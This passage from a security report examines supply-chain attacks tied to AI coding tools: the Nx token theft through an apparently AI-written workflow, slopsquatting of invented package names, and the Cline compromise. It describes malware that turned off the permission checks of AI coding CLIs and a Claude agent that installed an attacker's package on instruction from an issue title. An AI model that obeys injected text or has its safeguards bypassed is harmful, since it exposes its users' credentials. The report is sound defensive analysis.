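*Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) tracks a similar campaign from September that planted more than 13,500 branches through over 850 accounts. A recent GitHub control blocked the theft in public repositories, but the theft still succeeded in some private ones. Teams also tend to be less careful in private repositories. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of the public ones.

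### Blocking secrets before a commit

An automatic check at commit or upload can stop both the filled-in placeholder and the shared MCP file. GitHub's push protection runs when a developer uploads commits, and a scanner on the developer's machine can run earlier. Both work regardless of who wrote the file and don't depend on the agent following an instruction. They can still miss keys from new providers and invented passwords, such as `drill-and-ladder`, that have no recognizable format.

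In 2026 GitHub also made its secret scanner available to coding agents through its MCP server, so an agent can check its changes and move a key out of the code before committing. The repository must have GitHub's Secret Protection product, and in GitHub's example the developer has to ask for the scan. An agent may not run the scan unless asked, so the scanner is best combined with automatic blocking.

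GitGuardian advises teams to keep MCP configuration files out of version control and to take credentials from a secrets manager, which stores them centrally. Some tools let a shared file refer to an environment variable, so each developer supplies the key locally. This keeps the key out of the commit, but the agent can often still read the variable and print it, as many of the skills in Chen's study did.

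### Keeping keys away from the model

A credential broker can prevent leaks through prompts and logs by storing the key outside the agent's environment. To use a service, the agent names the connection, and the broker adds the key to the outgoing request. Because the model never receives the key, it can't copy the key into a file or reveal it in response to hostile text.

Kenney and colleagues at the AI company Corvic tested the company's own broker in September 2026. An agent's code could read data from a GitHub account through the broker, but the researchers found no key in the environment variables, the usual credential files or the request as the code had prepared it. The broker also didn't send the GitHub key to other websites. All 16 checks had the expected security result. This was a small test by the vendor, and it left out some attacks, including redirects from an approved website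 to another. A separate connection failed because the broker sent the key in a form that the service didn't accept.

The broker also can't detect when a permitted request is harmful. If the connection allows the agent to delete repositories, hostile text may still cause it to delete one. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend narrow permissions for each connection, and human approval for deletions, publishing and changes to production.

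### Short-lived credentials and revocation

A short-lived cloud token, such as one a workflow gets through OpenID Connect, is useless to someone who finds it in an old log or commit. Ganesan proposes something similar for agents. Each service would have a separate key that never leaves the computer's security chip, a person would sign a statement of what the agent may do, and risky actions would need fresh approval. The design has not been fully implemented, so its benefits are still theoretical.

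A short-lived credential is still a risk if it has broad rights. The wfx-loot script used the access it found to create permanent AWS keys and to let any AWS account use one of the victim's roles. An attacker can do this with a one-hour token if the token can change access settings. Most deployment jobs for a service like the tool library don't need that right every day, so a team can reserve it for a separate job that a person has to approve.

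The owner of a leaked secret has to revoke it even after removing it from the repository. Most of the skill developers whom Chen and colleagues alerted removed their credentials, but these remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories. Revocation is also the only remedy for a key that a model has memorized, because the owner can't delete it from the training data. Revoking publishing tokens is especially urgent, as the 2025 theft of one from the build tool Nx showed.

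After an attack like wfx-loot, the attacker can still have access even if the owner replaces every secret. In Azure, the script adds a trust setting that lets workflows in the compromised repository sign in without a stored key. This setting and the changed AWS role both keep working after the owner rotates all the tokens, so the owner has to find and remove them in every cloud account that the affected workflows could reach.

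## An AI-written workflow and the theft of the Nx publishing token

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript and TypeScript projects, with about six million installs a week. In August 2025, an attacker stole the token for publishing its packages on npm by opening a pull request with shell commands in its title. The commands ran because of a workflow, added three days earlier, that checked the format of pull-request titles. Claude Code probably wrote at least part of that workflow.

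### From the merge to the malicious packages

Nx's security advisory, which OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces, includes a detailed timeline in US Eastern time.

| Date | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| August 21 | 4:31 PM | Nx merges the workflow |
| | 10:48 PM | A post on X warns that outsiders can inject commands through it |
| August 22 | 3:17 PM | The Nx team notices the post |
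| | 3:45 PM | The team removes the workflow from the main branch |
| August 24 | 5:04 PM | The attacker opens the pull request and steals the publishing token within minutes |
| August 26 | 6:32 PM | The first malicious packages appear on npm |
| | 8:30 PM | A user reports them on GitHub |
| | 9:58 PM | A team member sees the report |
| | 10:44 PM | npm removes most of the malicious versions |
| August 27 | 6:20 AM | npm removes the rest |
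| | 3:14 PM | Nx removes the workflow from its old branches |

The team removed the workflow two days before the attack, within half an hour of noticing the warning. The fix failed because older branches still contained a copy. At the time, GitHub ran this kind of workflow from the branch that a pull request asked to change. Whoever opens a pull request chooses that branch, so the attacker could still run the workflow by choosing an older one.

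The cleanup after the attack was easy to get wrong. GitHub Security Lab (2025) found the workflow on two branches, but by then Nx had tightened its publishing rules, which limited the harm the workflow could still do.

GitHub later closed this gap for everyone. According to its *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), `pull_request_target` workflows have run only from the repository's default branch since December 8, 2025. Deleting a flawed workflow from that branch now disables it.

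### How a title became a command

The dangerous parts of the workflow looked much like this:

```yaml
on:
  pull_request_target:
    types: [opened, edited]

# and further down, in the job's steps:
      - name: Check the title
        run: |
          echo "Checking: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}"
```

GitHub replaces the expression in double braces with the title before the shell starts. The shell receives a single script, with nothing to mark the title as a stranger's text. A title such as "Fix photo upload" appears in the log as intended, but if the title contains shell syntax, the shell executes it. The quotation marks don't prevent this, because a shell also runs certain commands inside double quotes. This is script injection, and it works like the SQL injection in Pearce's tests of Copilot, with a shell in place of the database.

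An injected command can only do what the workflow has the rights to do, and in this case the trigger determined those rights. With GitHub's ordinary `pull_request` trigger, a workflow started by an outsider's pull request gets no secrets and can't write to the repository. GitHub Security Lab explains that this is deliberate, because building a stranger's code can execute anything the stranger put into it. For jobs that need more rights, such as managing pull requests, GitHub offers `pull_request_target`, which runs the repository's own workflow with the repository's rights, even if the pull request comes from an outsider.

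Datadog Security Labs' *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) describes the assumption behind this trigger, which is that the workflow runs trusted code from the repository and only reads untrusted details of the pull request. Nx's title check seemed to fit that description because it only needed to read a title, not run the contributor's code. A reviewer who had learned never to build a stranger's code under this trigger could still have approved the file, since the danger lay in how the script handled the title.

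*S1ngularity*, Nx's post-mortem (Strumpflohner, 2025), explains that the remaining condition was GitHub's original default setting, still in place on the repository, which let every workflow's GITHUB_TOKEN write to it. GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but left existing ones unchanged. The injected commands therefore obtained a token that could create branches and start other workflows.

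One of those other workflows, `publish.yml`, published Nx's packages and had access to the npm token. Team members could start it by hand, so a program with the right GitHub token could also start it through GitHub's API. The attacker prepared a version of the code that sent the npm token to an outside address, started the workflow with that version, and then deleted the traces.

Nx had protected its main branch against direct changes, but the attacker did not need to change that branch. *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack* (Houwing, 2025) points out that the npm token was a repository secret, so a workflow on any branch could use it. The token was also available to every step of the publishing job, including the build scripts, although only the final step needed it.

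The Nx team underestimated the warning because they had overlooked the GITHUB_TOKEN, which every workflow receives automatically. Their title check used no secrets of its own, and they wrote in the advisory that they "did not fully understand how this would compromise any secrets".

### A safe version of the title check

A project that wants every title to start with a word such as "fix" can check this without giving outsiders any rights:

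```yaml
name: Check pull request title
on:
  pull_request:
    types: [opened, edited, synchronize, reopened]
permissions: {}
jobs:
  title:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - name: Check the title
        env:
          PR_TITLE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.title }}
        run: |
          pattern='^(feat|fix|docs): .+'
          if [[ ! "$PR_TITLE" =~ $pattern ]]; then
            echo "Start the title with feat:, fix: or docs:"
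            exit 1
          fi
```

GitHub now puts the title in an environment variable, and the script refers to the variable by name. The shell treats the variable's value as text, whatever characters it contains. The quotation marks around `$PR_TITLE` keep the shell from splitting the title at spaces or replacing an asterisk with file names. Houwing's corrected example omits them, which can garble the title but doesn't let it run commands.

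The ordinary `pull_request` trigger and the empty `permissions` setting limit the damage if somebody later reintroduces the mistake. According to GitHub (2023), an injection flaw has minimal impact when outsiders can reach it only through that trigger. The explicit setting is also more dependable than the repository's default. GitHub warns, in documentation quoted by Houwing, that the privileged trigger grants a token with write access unless the workflow itself specifies permissions.

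The publishing workflow also needed a fix. Houwing recommends storing a publishing token as an environment secret that only certain branches can use. This restriction would have kept the token from the attacker's new branch.

### The evidence that AI wrote the workflow

Houwing, who writes for the consultancy Xebia, concludes that the workflow "was generated by AI" and reproduces the note "Generated with Claude Code". *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025), by the security company Snyk, is more cautious. A September 1 update says Claude Code was "estimated" to have generated the contribution but doesn't explain the estimate. Neither Nx's advisory nor its post-mortem mentions AI in connection with the workflow's origin.

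The note is good evidence that somebody used Claude Code to prepare the change. It doesn't show who chose the privileged trigger or wrote the line with the title, since a developer may have asked for that trigger or edited the file afterwards. GitGuardian's counts of leaked secrets have the same limitation. Nx didn't mention AI, but that is only weak evidence that AI wasn't involved, because the company was mainly explaining how the attack worked and what users should do.

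A model therefore probably wrote the flaw. If so, this is a rare case in which a serious attack can be traced to specific AI-written pipeline code. However, most of the damage described below did not depend on who wrote the file. The attacker needed a flawed workflow, a write token and an accessible publishing secret, and at least the last two resulted from earlier decisions by people.

### What the owners' approval missed

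Strumpflohner writes that every Nx pull request, including this one, needed explicit approval from one or more designated owners. But in the advisory, the team acknowledges that it missed the warning in GitHub's documentation about the trigger's elevated permissions.

Datadog Security Labs notes that GitHub had published advice on the misuse of this trigger more than four years before the attack. *Script injections*, a page in GitHub's documentation, uses a pull-request-title check as its example of the flaw. But the file gives a reader who doesn't already know the risk little reason to look it up. It is short, its purpose is harmless, and the dangerous trigger differs from the ordinary one by a single word. A reviewer who knew that word would have asked why a script that printed a title needed write access.

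The team had no automated check for workflows when it merged the file. According to Houwing, both CodeQL and actionlint, a free checker for workflow files, would have detected the injection. Nx enabled CodeQL on August 22, seven minutes after removing the flawed file from the main branch, and the scanner reported no critical problems. That result may have made the fix look more complete than it was.

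The public warning gave the team a second chance to stop the attack. The team made what it called "a cursory review" and removed the file. Someone familiar with the trigger would have known to check the other branches, and the attacker did not strike until two days later. The owners lacked expert knowledge both when they approved the change and when they judged how serious the warning was.

Strumpflohner says the "one critical mistake" was a design that let anyone who gained access to the repository publish to npm. This is a fair point, since reviewers will always miss some flaws, but the review still mattered. A knowledgeable reviewer could have stopped this attack by changing one word. Redesigning the publishing process took the team more work and, as later events showed, did not remove the risk.

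### The stolen secrets

The malicious packages contained a script that npm ran automatically after installation. On Linux and macOS, it collected GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets. It then uploaded what it found to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. It also added a command to the victim's shell settings that tried to shut down the computer whenever a new terminal opened.

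Some victims had never used Nx in a project. They had Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor that installed the latest version of Nx in the background to check its version number. Opening the editor while the latest version was malicious was enough to run the malware.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets made public, and that Wiz's researchers and others verified over 2,000 distinct secrets. In a second wave, someone used the stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts. Thousands of the credentials in those repositories were still valid. In a third wave, two compromised users exposed more than 500 repositories belonging to one organization.

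The malware's most unusual feature was its use of AI. It looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the victim's machine, turned off their permission checks, and prompted them to list files that might contain secrets. Wiz found that this added little. About half of the victims had such a tool, almost a quarter of the requests to Claude ended in a refusal, and many searches covered only Nx's own folder. The AI tools helped steal about 20,000 files in Wiz's sample, but these contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, and ordinary code had already taken the tokens.

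Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had taken down the repositories containing the stolen data. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Wiz contacted over 50 large organizations directly, and most had not known they were affected.

Published accounts differ on how long the packages were available. Nx's figure of four hours fits the time from the first release to npm's main removal. Snyk's figure of about 5 hours and 20 minutes matches the time in its own timeline from the first release to the revocation of Nx's publishing access, more than an hour after the removal. Two less common packages, `@nx/key` and `@nx/enterprise-cloud`, were available for almost 12 hours. The stolen data was public for around eight hours, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025). The longest of these periods is the safest for anyone checking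 whether they were affected.

### From a developer's token to a company's cloud

Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes how a single stolen token led to an attack on an unnamed company. Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, investigated the attack. An employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension, and the malware published the employee's GitHub token. Someone first used the token later that day.

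Two days after the infection, a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 began searching the company's GitHub environment. It obtained a service account's credentials with a tool that runs malicious pipelines to extract secrets. The next day, the group used that account to get into the company's production environment on Amazon's cloud.

The company's pipelines used OpenID Connect instead of a permanent Amazon key. But the deployment role they accessed this way could create new roles, so the attackers used it to give themselves full administrator rights. They copied files from storage, shut down production servers and databases, and made all of the company's internal repositories public. The company noticed the attack three days after the initial infection and quickly removed the attackers.

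As with wfx-loot, temporary credentials gave little protection because they came with such broad rights. Google advises that a role that only updates existing infrastructure should not be able to create other roles.

### Provenance and trusted publishing

Recent genuine versions of Nx came with provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The malicious versions had none because the attacker published them directly with the stolen token. The missing record helped the Nx team recognize them, but it didn't protect users. npm makes provenance available for checking but still installs packages without it.

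On August 27, Nx switched all its packages to trusted publishing. npm now accepts a new version only from a workflow the project named in advance, which proves its identity through OpenID Connect. The project no longer needs a long-lived npm token, so an attacker can't steal one and publish from elsewhere. Nx also requires a person to confirm each release with a second login factor, and its tools now check provenance before they run the latest version of Nx.

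Another change required approval before any outside contributor's pull request can start a pipeline. This is useful in general, but it might not have stopped the original attack because, as Strumpflohner explains, the privileged trigger bypasses the normal restrictions on outsiders' workflows.

Trusted publishing has a limit too. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of popular web libraries, in about six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack already used trusted publishing, and npm accepted the packages as genuine. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) reports that the attackers exploited a misuse of `pull_request_target`, planted files in a cache that the project's own workflows shared, and read the publishing credential from the memory of a runner.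 They didn't need a permanent token because they had reached the machine that npm trusted. Requiring a person to confirm publication, as Nx had done, adds a separate barrier against this kind of attack.

The TanStack attack also reached Nx. Hsu (2026) reports in *Postmortem* that an Nx contributor's machine installed one of the malicious TanStack packages during a routine update. A week later, a malicious version of the Nx Console extension was available for 39 minutes. The protections Nx had announced in 2025 covered its npm packages, but editors get extensions from separate marketplaces. Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious 'Nx Console' VS Code Extension* reports that a GitHub employee's machine had the malicious extension and that the attacker gained access to about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

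### The same mistake in other projects

People were making this mistake before coding agents existed. In January 2021, about five months before GitHub released its preview of Copilot, GitHub Security Lab (2021) reported that a workflow in the database project Hasura pasted a pull request's title into a script under the same privileged trigger. The maintainers fixed it within a week.

Two months after the Nx attack, the web framework Astro disclosed nearly the same flaw. Its workflow inserted the title into a shell command while assembling a prompt for an AI model, so an outsider could run commands on the runner before the model read the title. Astro's *Validate Changesets workflow vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2025) suggests passing the title through an environment variable, as in the safe version above. The person who found the flaw demonstrated it in a private copy. The advisory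 doesn't mention any real attack or identify who or what wrote the workflow.

Datadog Security Labs found that 38% of organizations had at least one GitHub workflow open to script injection or with a dangerous trigger. An organization counts even if only one of its workflows is flawed, so the share of flawed workflows is probably much lower. Datadog also sells a tool that detects these problems. Even so, the figure suggests that Nx was not an exception. It doesn't separate AI-written workflows from human-written ones, and no comparison shows whether models now write unsafe workflows more often than people do.

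GitHub has made some of these mistakes harder to make. In June 2026 it released a new version of `checkout`, the standard action for downloading a repository's code. By default, the new version blocks the most common unsafe ways of fetching an outsider's code under the privileged trigger, and GitHub (2026) planned to extend this to older supported versions in July. Workflows pinned to one exact version, a practice GitHub otherwise recommends, don't get the protection until somebody updates them. The new default wouldn't have helped Nx, because the attacker's commands arrived in the title and the workflow didn't have to download the attacker's code to run them.

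## Packages that AI models invent and attackers can register

The Nx attacker had to steal a token to publish malware under a name that developers already trusted. An attacker doesn't need a stolen token if AI models recommend packages that don't exist, because anyone can register an unused name on npm or on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

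### From an invented name to an installed package

Suppose the tool library's developer asks for code that finds damage in photos. The model writes the code and adds a `pip install` command with a plausible package name that it invented, an error called a package hallucination. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the developer looks for something else.

To exploit invented package names, an attacker asks one or more models many ordinary programming questions, collects the package names in the answers, and publishes malware under the names missing from the registry. When a developer or coding agent later gets one of these names from a model and tries to install the package, the installation succeeds. The attacker's code then runs with the permissions of whoever installed it, which on a pipeline runner may include access to the publishing token.

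The attacker never contacts the victim, so the attack depends on models inventing the same package name again. A name that appears in one answer out of thousands will probably never reach a victim, but one that appears whenever someone asks about, for example, damaged photos keeps reaching new victims. If models from several companies invent the same name, it can reach the users of all of them.

Registries' logs of failed requests show which missing names people try to install most often. In *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Nesbitt recounts discussing these logs with Seth Larson, who suggested the term "slopsquatting" for registering package names that AI models invent. The term combines "slop", slang for poor AI output, with "squatting" on a name.

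### Invention rates in 2024 and 2026

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript samples from 16 models. About half the prompts came from popular questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and the rest from descriptions of real packages. The researchers extracted package names from install commands, asked each model which packages the code or task required, and compared the names with lists from PyPI and npm. Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so most of the names came from the follow-up questions. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. At the 2025 USENIX Security Symposium, the researchers reported averages of 21.7% for open models and 5.2% for commercial ones.

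The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can therefore find names that recur reliably by repeating prompts. However, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the models.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the package names they produced against the live registries.

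| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

DeepSeek, an open model, now invents package names at about the same rate as the commercial models. But the lowest rate is still no lower than the 3.59% that Spracklen and colleagues measured for GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison is approximate, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements instead of asking the models follow-up questions. Churilov also ran the Claude models without extended thinking and GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning, so developers who allow more reasoning may see fewer invented names.

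The five models had 104 invented package names in common, but outsiders can't register all of them. Four are in an npm scope, a name prefix that belongs to one organization. PyPI also blocks some names, and it told Churilov that 41 names on an earlier version of the list were still open to registration. Churilov estimates that the models' answers cost about $1,160, so an attacker could afford a similar search.

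### Models that look names up

Churilov did not test agents, which can search a registry before installing anything. The closest measurement of invented packages is in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), where eight open models invented 24.7% of their Python packages unaided and 11.5% when first given relevant information from a search. Without search, these models invented far more names than Churilov's did, so the result may not carry over to leading agents.

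Checking that a package exists mainly catches names that nobody has registered, and installing those would have failed anyway. Once an attacker registers a name, it passes the check. In *Slopsquatting* (2026), Schipper looked up four names that a recent paper gave as examples of model inventions and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and was last updated in 2012, while the PDF tool is `tabula-py`. A more useful check also covers what the package is and who published it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes an experimental coding agent that examines a package's metadata and, if the name looks suspicious, queries the model again.

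Coding agents don't always check that an address is correct before downloading from it. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked coding tools to download a popular GitHub project by its short name, which left the tools to supply the owner's account. The researchers controlled a repository at a wrong address that models tended to produce. Cursor, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, fetched the planted repository in 7 of 20 attempts, and Windsurf fetched it in all 20, although both tools could have searched for the right owner first.

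### Names that researchers registered

Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that AI models kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli`, although the real tool comes in a package with a different name. Lanyado registered an empty package under the recommended name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*. Automated scanners download many new packages, so Lanyado published a second package as a control to account for those downloads.

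*Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports a lower figure of 15,000 downloads and cautions that AI-generated code may not have caused them. Alibaba had put the wrong command in the instructions for one of its projects, so some developers may have copied it from there.

In January 2026 a researcher at the security company Aikido registered the package name `react-codeshift`, an apparent blend of the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name to a batch of 47 AI-generated agent skills from October 2025. People copied the skills without checking them, and the name spread to 237 repositories. After an initial burst of downloads by scanners, the empty package got one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the skills, which is plausible, but a download by a person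 running the same command would look identical in the statistics.

People also create this risk without AI when they refer to unregistered packages. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the official documentation of MikroORM, a database tool, and finding an instruction to run a package nobody had registered.

### Malware under plausible names

Lanyado and Eriksen showed that people or agents will install an invented package, but their packages were harmless. Actual attacks are harder to identify because attackers rarely explain why they chose a name.

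The malicious npm package `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, according to *What is Slopsquatting?* by Durnas, who writes for Aikido. The real package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, a name that either a model or a person typing from memory could easily shorten. Durnas acknowledges that Aikido can't prove what the attacker intended.

Another malicious package, `events-channel`, had 168,000 downloads by June 2026. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks such packages, describes the name in one place as hallucinated by a model and in another as a typosquat, a name meant to catch typing errors.

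In August 2026 a campaign put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) links the names to AI hallucinations, but they could also be explained by dependency confusion, where an installer picks an attacker's public package over a company's private package of the same name. Attackers used this trick before AI models wrote much code. One package that OpenSourceMalware analyzed, `checkout-mobile-bnpl` version 35.6.9, has a name that sounds like a company's internal package, and its high version number could make an installer prefer it to the private original.

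Churilov's data are stronger evidence because they show that a model invented the names before anyone registered them. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the files in 22 of the others, so more could be malicious, though researchers also register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had previously been used for malware.

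Churilov also accidentally published the list of shared names, which stayed public for six months. Only one of the 104 names was registered in that time, and its package was empty. The unpublished names were registered at about the same rate. If attackers had been searching hard for such names, they would probably have registered more, but few people may have seen the list.

Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, gives a second-hand account of the case closest to a successful attack. An engineer at the software company Softjourn had an agent that recommended an invented package, which an attacker had already registered. Company rules required a manual check, and the engineer stopped after finding that the repository was only a few days old and had almost no downloads. None of these cases has a documented victim who lost credentials because a model invented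 a package name.

### Images, actions, charts and modules

Infrastructure files also refer to components that other people publish, such as container images, GitHub Actions, Terraform modules (reusable templates) and Helm charts (ready-made sets of Kubernetes manifests that the Helm tool installs). Whether an attacker can claim an invented name depends mostly on who owns the first part of that name.

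| Reference | Typical form | When an outsider can claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Hub image | `account/image` | If nobody has the account name |
| GitHub Action | `owner/repository@version` | If nobody has the owner's name |
| Terraform module in the public registry | `namespace/name/provider` | If nobody has the matching GitHub account |
| Helm chart | Repository address and chart name | If the address or its account is free |

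Only Docker can publish Docker Hub images with one-word names such as `python`, so an invented one-word image fails to download. An invented GitHub action under a real company's account also fails. If the model invents the account too, an attacker could register it, publish the action, and run code on the team's pipeline runner. A malicious Terraform module could use Terraform's cloud credential.

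There seem to be no published figures on how often models invent actions, charts or modules. For images, the only evidence is the few invented base images in *Refactoring for Dockerfile Quality*. Research on GitHub addresses suggests that models would make similar mistakes with actions. When Spira and colleagues asked models for recently popular projects by short name, 92% of the answers had the wrong owner. The test covered only about ten such projects, all too new for the models to know well. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the github.com addresses that models generated for Go packages did not exist. Well-known actions are probably safer, because their names appear in many public workflows.

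Models also invent settings, which is a different problem because nobody can register a setting:

```hcl
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "photos" {
  bucket       = "tool-library-photos"
  keep_private = true
}
```

Terraform rejects this file because `keep_private` doesn't exist. But Helm ignores unknown values unless a chart defines which ones it accepts, so an invented security setting can leave a container unprotected without causing an error.

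### What a pinned hash can and can't do

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a hash of the package's contents. Python developers can put the same information in a requirements file:

```text
<package>==1.0.0 --hash=sha256:<hash>
```

Once a project has recorded a package's hash, installation stops if someone replaces the file on the registry. But if the first download was the attacker's package, the recorded hash matches the malware, and every later build installs it. The same problem affects images pinned by digest and actions pinned to a commit. Pinning guarantees that the team gets the same thing each time, so somebody has to establish that the first choice was safe.

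Lockfiles can still stop some accidental additions. The command `npm ci` fails if the lockfile doesn't match the project's list of dependencies, so the build stops when an agent has added a package only to the list. If the agent adds the package with `npm install`, npm updates both files and the build goes ahead.

### Private registries and waiting periods

A private registry blocks invented names if it offers only packages the organization has approved. A registry that automatically fetches missing packages from npm or PyPI gives no protection by itself. Some organizations therefore scan packages first, but scanners miss some malicious ones. Red Hot Cyber (2025) describes 126 malicious npm packages, downloaded over 86,000 times, whose npm listings showed no dependencies even though they fetched code from outside addresses during installation. Turning off installation scripts is not enough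 either, because the packages in the August 2026 campaign ran their code when a program imported them.

With a waiting period, the installer ignores any version published within a set time, such as the last week. This works well when an attacker takes over a popular package, because somebody usually notices quickly. A week's delay would have blocked the package in the Softjourn story and the malicious Nx packages, which npm removed within hours. But an invented package has no legitimate maintainer to raise the alarm, and an attacker can register the name and wait out the delay. `events-channel` was still on npm a week and a half after OpenSourceMalware had reported it.

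### Approving each new dependency

A human reviewer can question the choice of package, but may not notice a new one in an ordinary review. *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) gives the example of a 400-line pull request that passes its tests and adds one line to the dependency list. A team can require separate approval for changes to that list and the lockfile, so that the reviewer has to consider the new package on its own.

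The reviewer should first look up the package name on the official website of the tool the developer wanted. This would catch both `tabula` and `huggingface-cli`. Searching for the name the model gave is less reliable because attackers can create convincing documentation and a GitHub project for a malicious package, as Spracklen and colleagues warn in a summary of their research, *Package Hallucinations* (2025). Durnas recommends checking who published the package and when, because malicious packages can also have steady downloads.

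Approval at the pull request may also come too late. An agent often installs a package to test its code before it submits anything, and by then any malware in the package has run on the developer's machine. Durnas therefore advises teams to treat installation by an agent as a privileged operation. The agent could install approved packages freely but would have to ask a person before downloading any other.

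## AI agents inside the pipeline and the Cline compromise

A developer at a keyboard can refuse when an agent asks to download a package, but on a pipeline runner there is usually nobody to ask. The agent may start because a stranger has opened an issue (a bug report or request on the project's GitHub page), and it reads the stranger's text while it has access to tools and credentials. Passing a title as plain data fixes the kind of script injection that occurred at Nx, but it doesn't stop prompt injection, because the agent still has to interpret the title.

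In February 2026, this became a practical problem for Cline, an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. Its maintainers had added a workflow in which Claude sorted and answered new issues. For seven weeks, anyone with a GitHub account could potentially have used that workflow to steal the tokens used to publish Cline.

### What the issue-sorting agent could do

The workflow used `claude-code-action`, Anthropic's action for running Claude Code in a pipeline. Cline had set it to respond to every GitHub user, as an agent that sorts public issues must. The workflow also pasted the issue's title straight into the agent's instructions and let the agent run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. Adnan Khan argues in *Clinejection* (2026) that sorting issues only requires reading files and running a few GitHub commands.

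According to Cline's post-mortem (2026), the maintainers had limited the workflow's GitHub token to reading the repository and writing to issues. The only secret the agent could access directly was the API key for Claude. Checking the token's permissions and the list of secrets would have been enough to catch the Nx flaw. A reviewer who made the same checks on Cline's workflow could reasonably have expected nothing worse than a strange reply or a large bill.

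### The cache between sorting and release

The agent could reach the release process through the build cache, where GitHub stores files such as downloaded packages so that later runs start faster. Khan explains that any workflow on a repository's main branch could read and write that branch's cache, even if the workflow file had no caching instructions. Cline's nightly release workflow restored its JavaScript packages from the same cache and then published with the project's tokens. Code that an attacker planted in the cache through the agent would therefore run in the same workflow as those tokens the following night.

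GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite a cache entry, but an attacker's code could replace one by filling the cache. Since November 2025, GitHub has deleted the least recently used entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB, so the code could push out the genuine entries and add its own within one run. GitHub previously cleared old entries only once a day, which made the attack much harder.

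Cline's workflow for main releases required a maintainer's approval and didn't restore anything from the cache. The nightly workflow had neither protection, but anyone who stole one of its tokens could also publish a main release. This was possible because the two marketplaces for the editor extension issue tokens per publisher rather than per extension, and Cline published its nightly and main command-line versions under the same npm package name.

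### From private report to unauthorized release

| Date (2026, Pacific Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1 | Khan reports the flaw privately, then tries three more times without a useful reply |
| January 28 | An unknown account opens an issue with hostile instructions in the title |
| January 31 to February 3 | Nightly release runs fail in an unusual way |
| February 9 | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes |
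| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan they have working npm and OpenVSX tokens, and Khan alerts Cline |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing token |
| February 17, 3:26 AM | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool with an old npm token |
| February 17, 11:23 AM | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |

Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. The team checked npm's page of tokens for the organization, which showed none active, but that page didn't list the exposed token. Trying that token would have been a better test. The anonymous message had also given the team a specific reason to doubt that the replacement was complete, and the team later told Khan that it should have investigated more carefully.

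### What is known about the thief

Khan demonstrated the start of the attack on a copy of Cline's repository. In every attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 followed an instruction in an issue title and installed a package that Khan controlled, which ran Khan's code on the runner. Khan did not attack Cline's own repository or steal its tokens. The evidence for the later steps is how GitHub's cache worked and Khan's use of the same technique in other projects.

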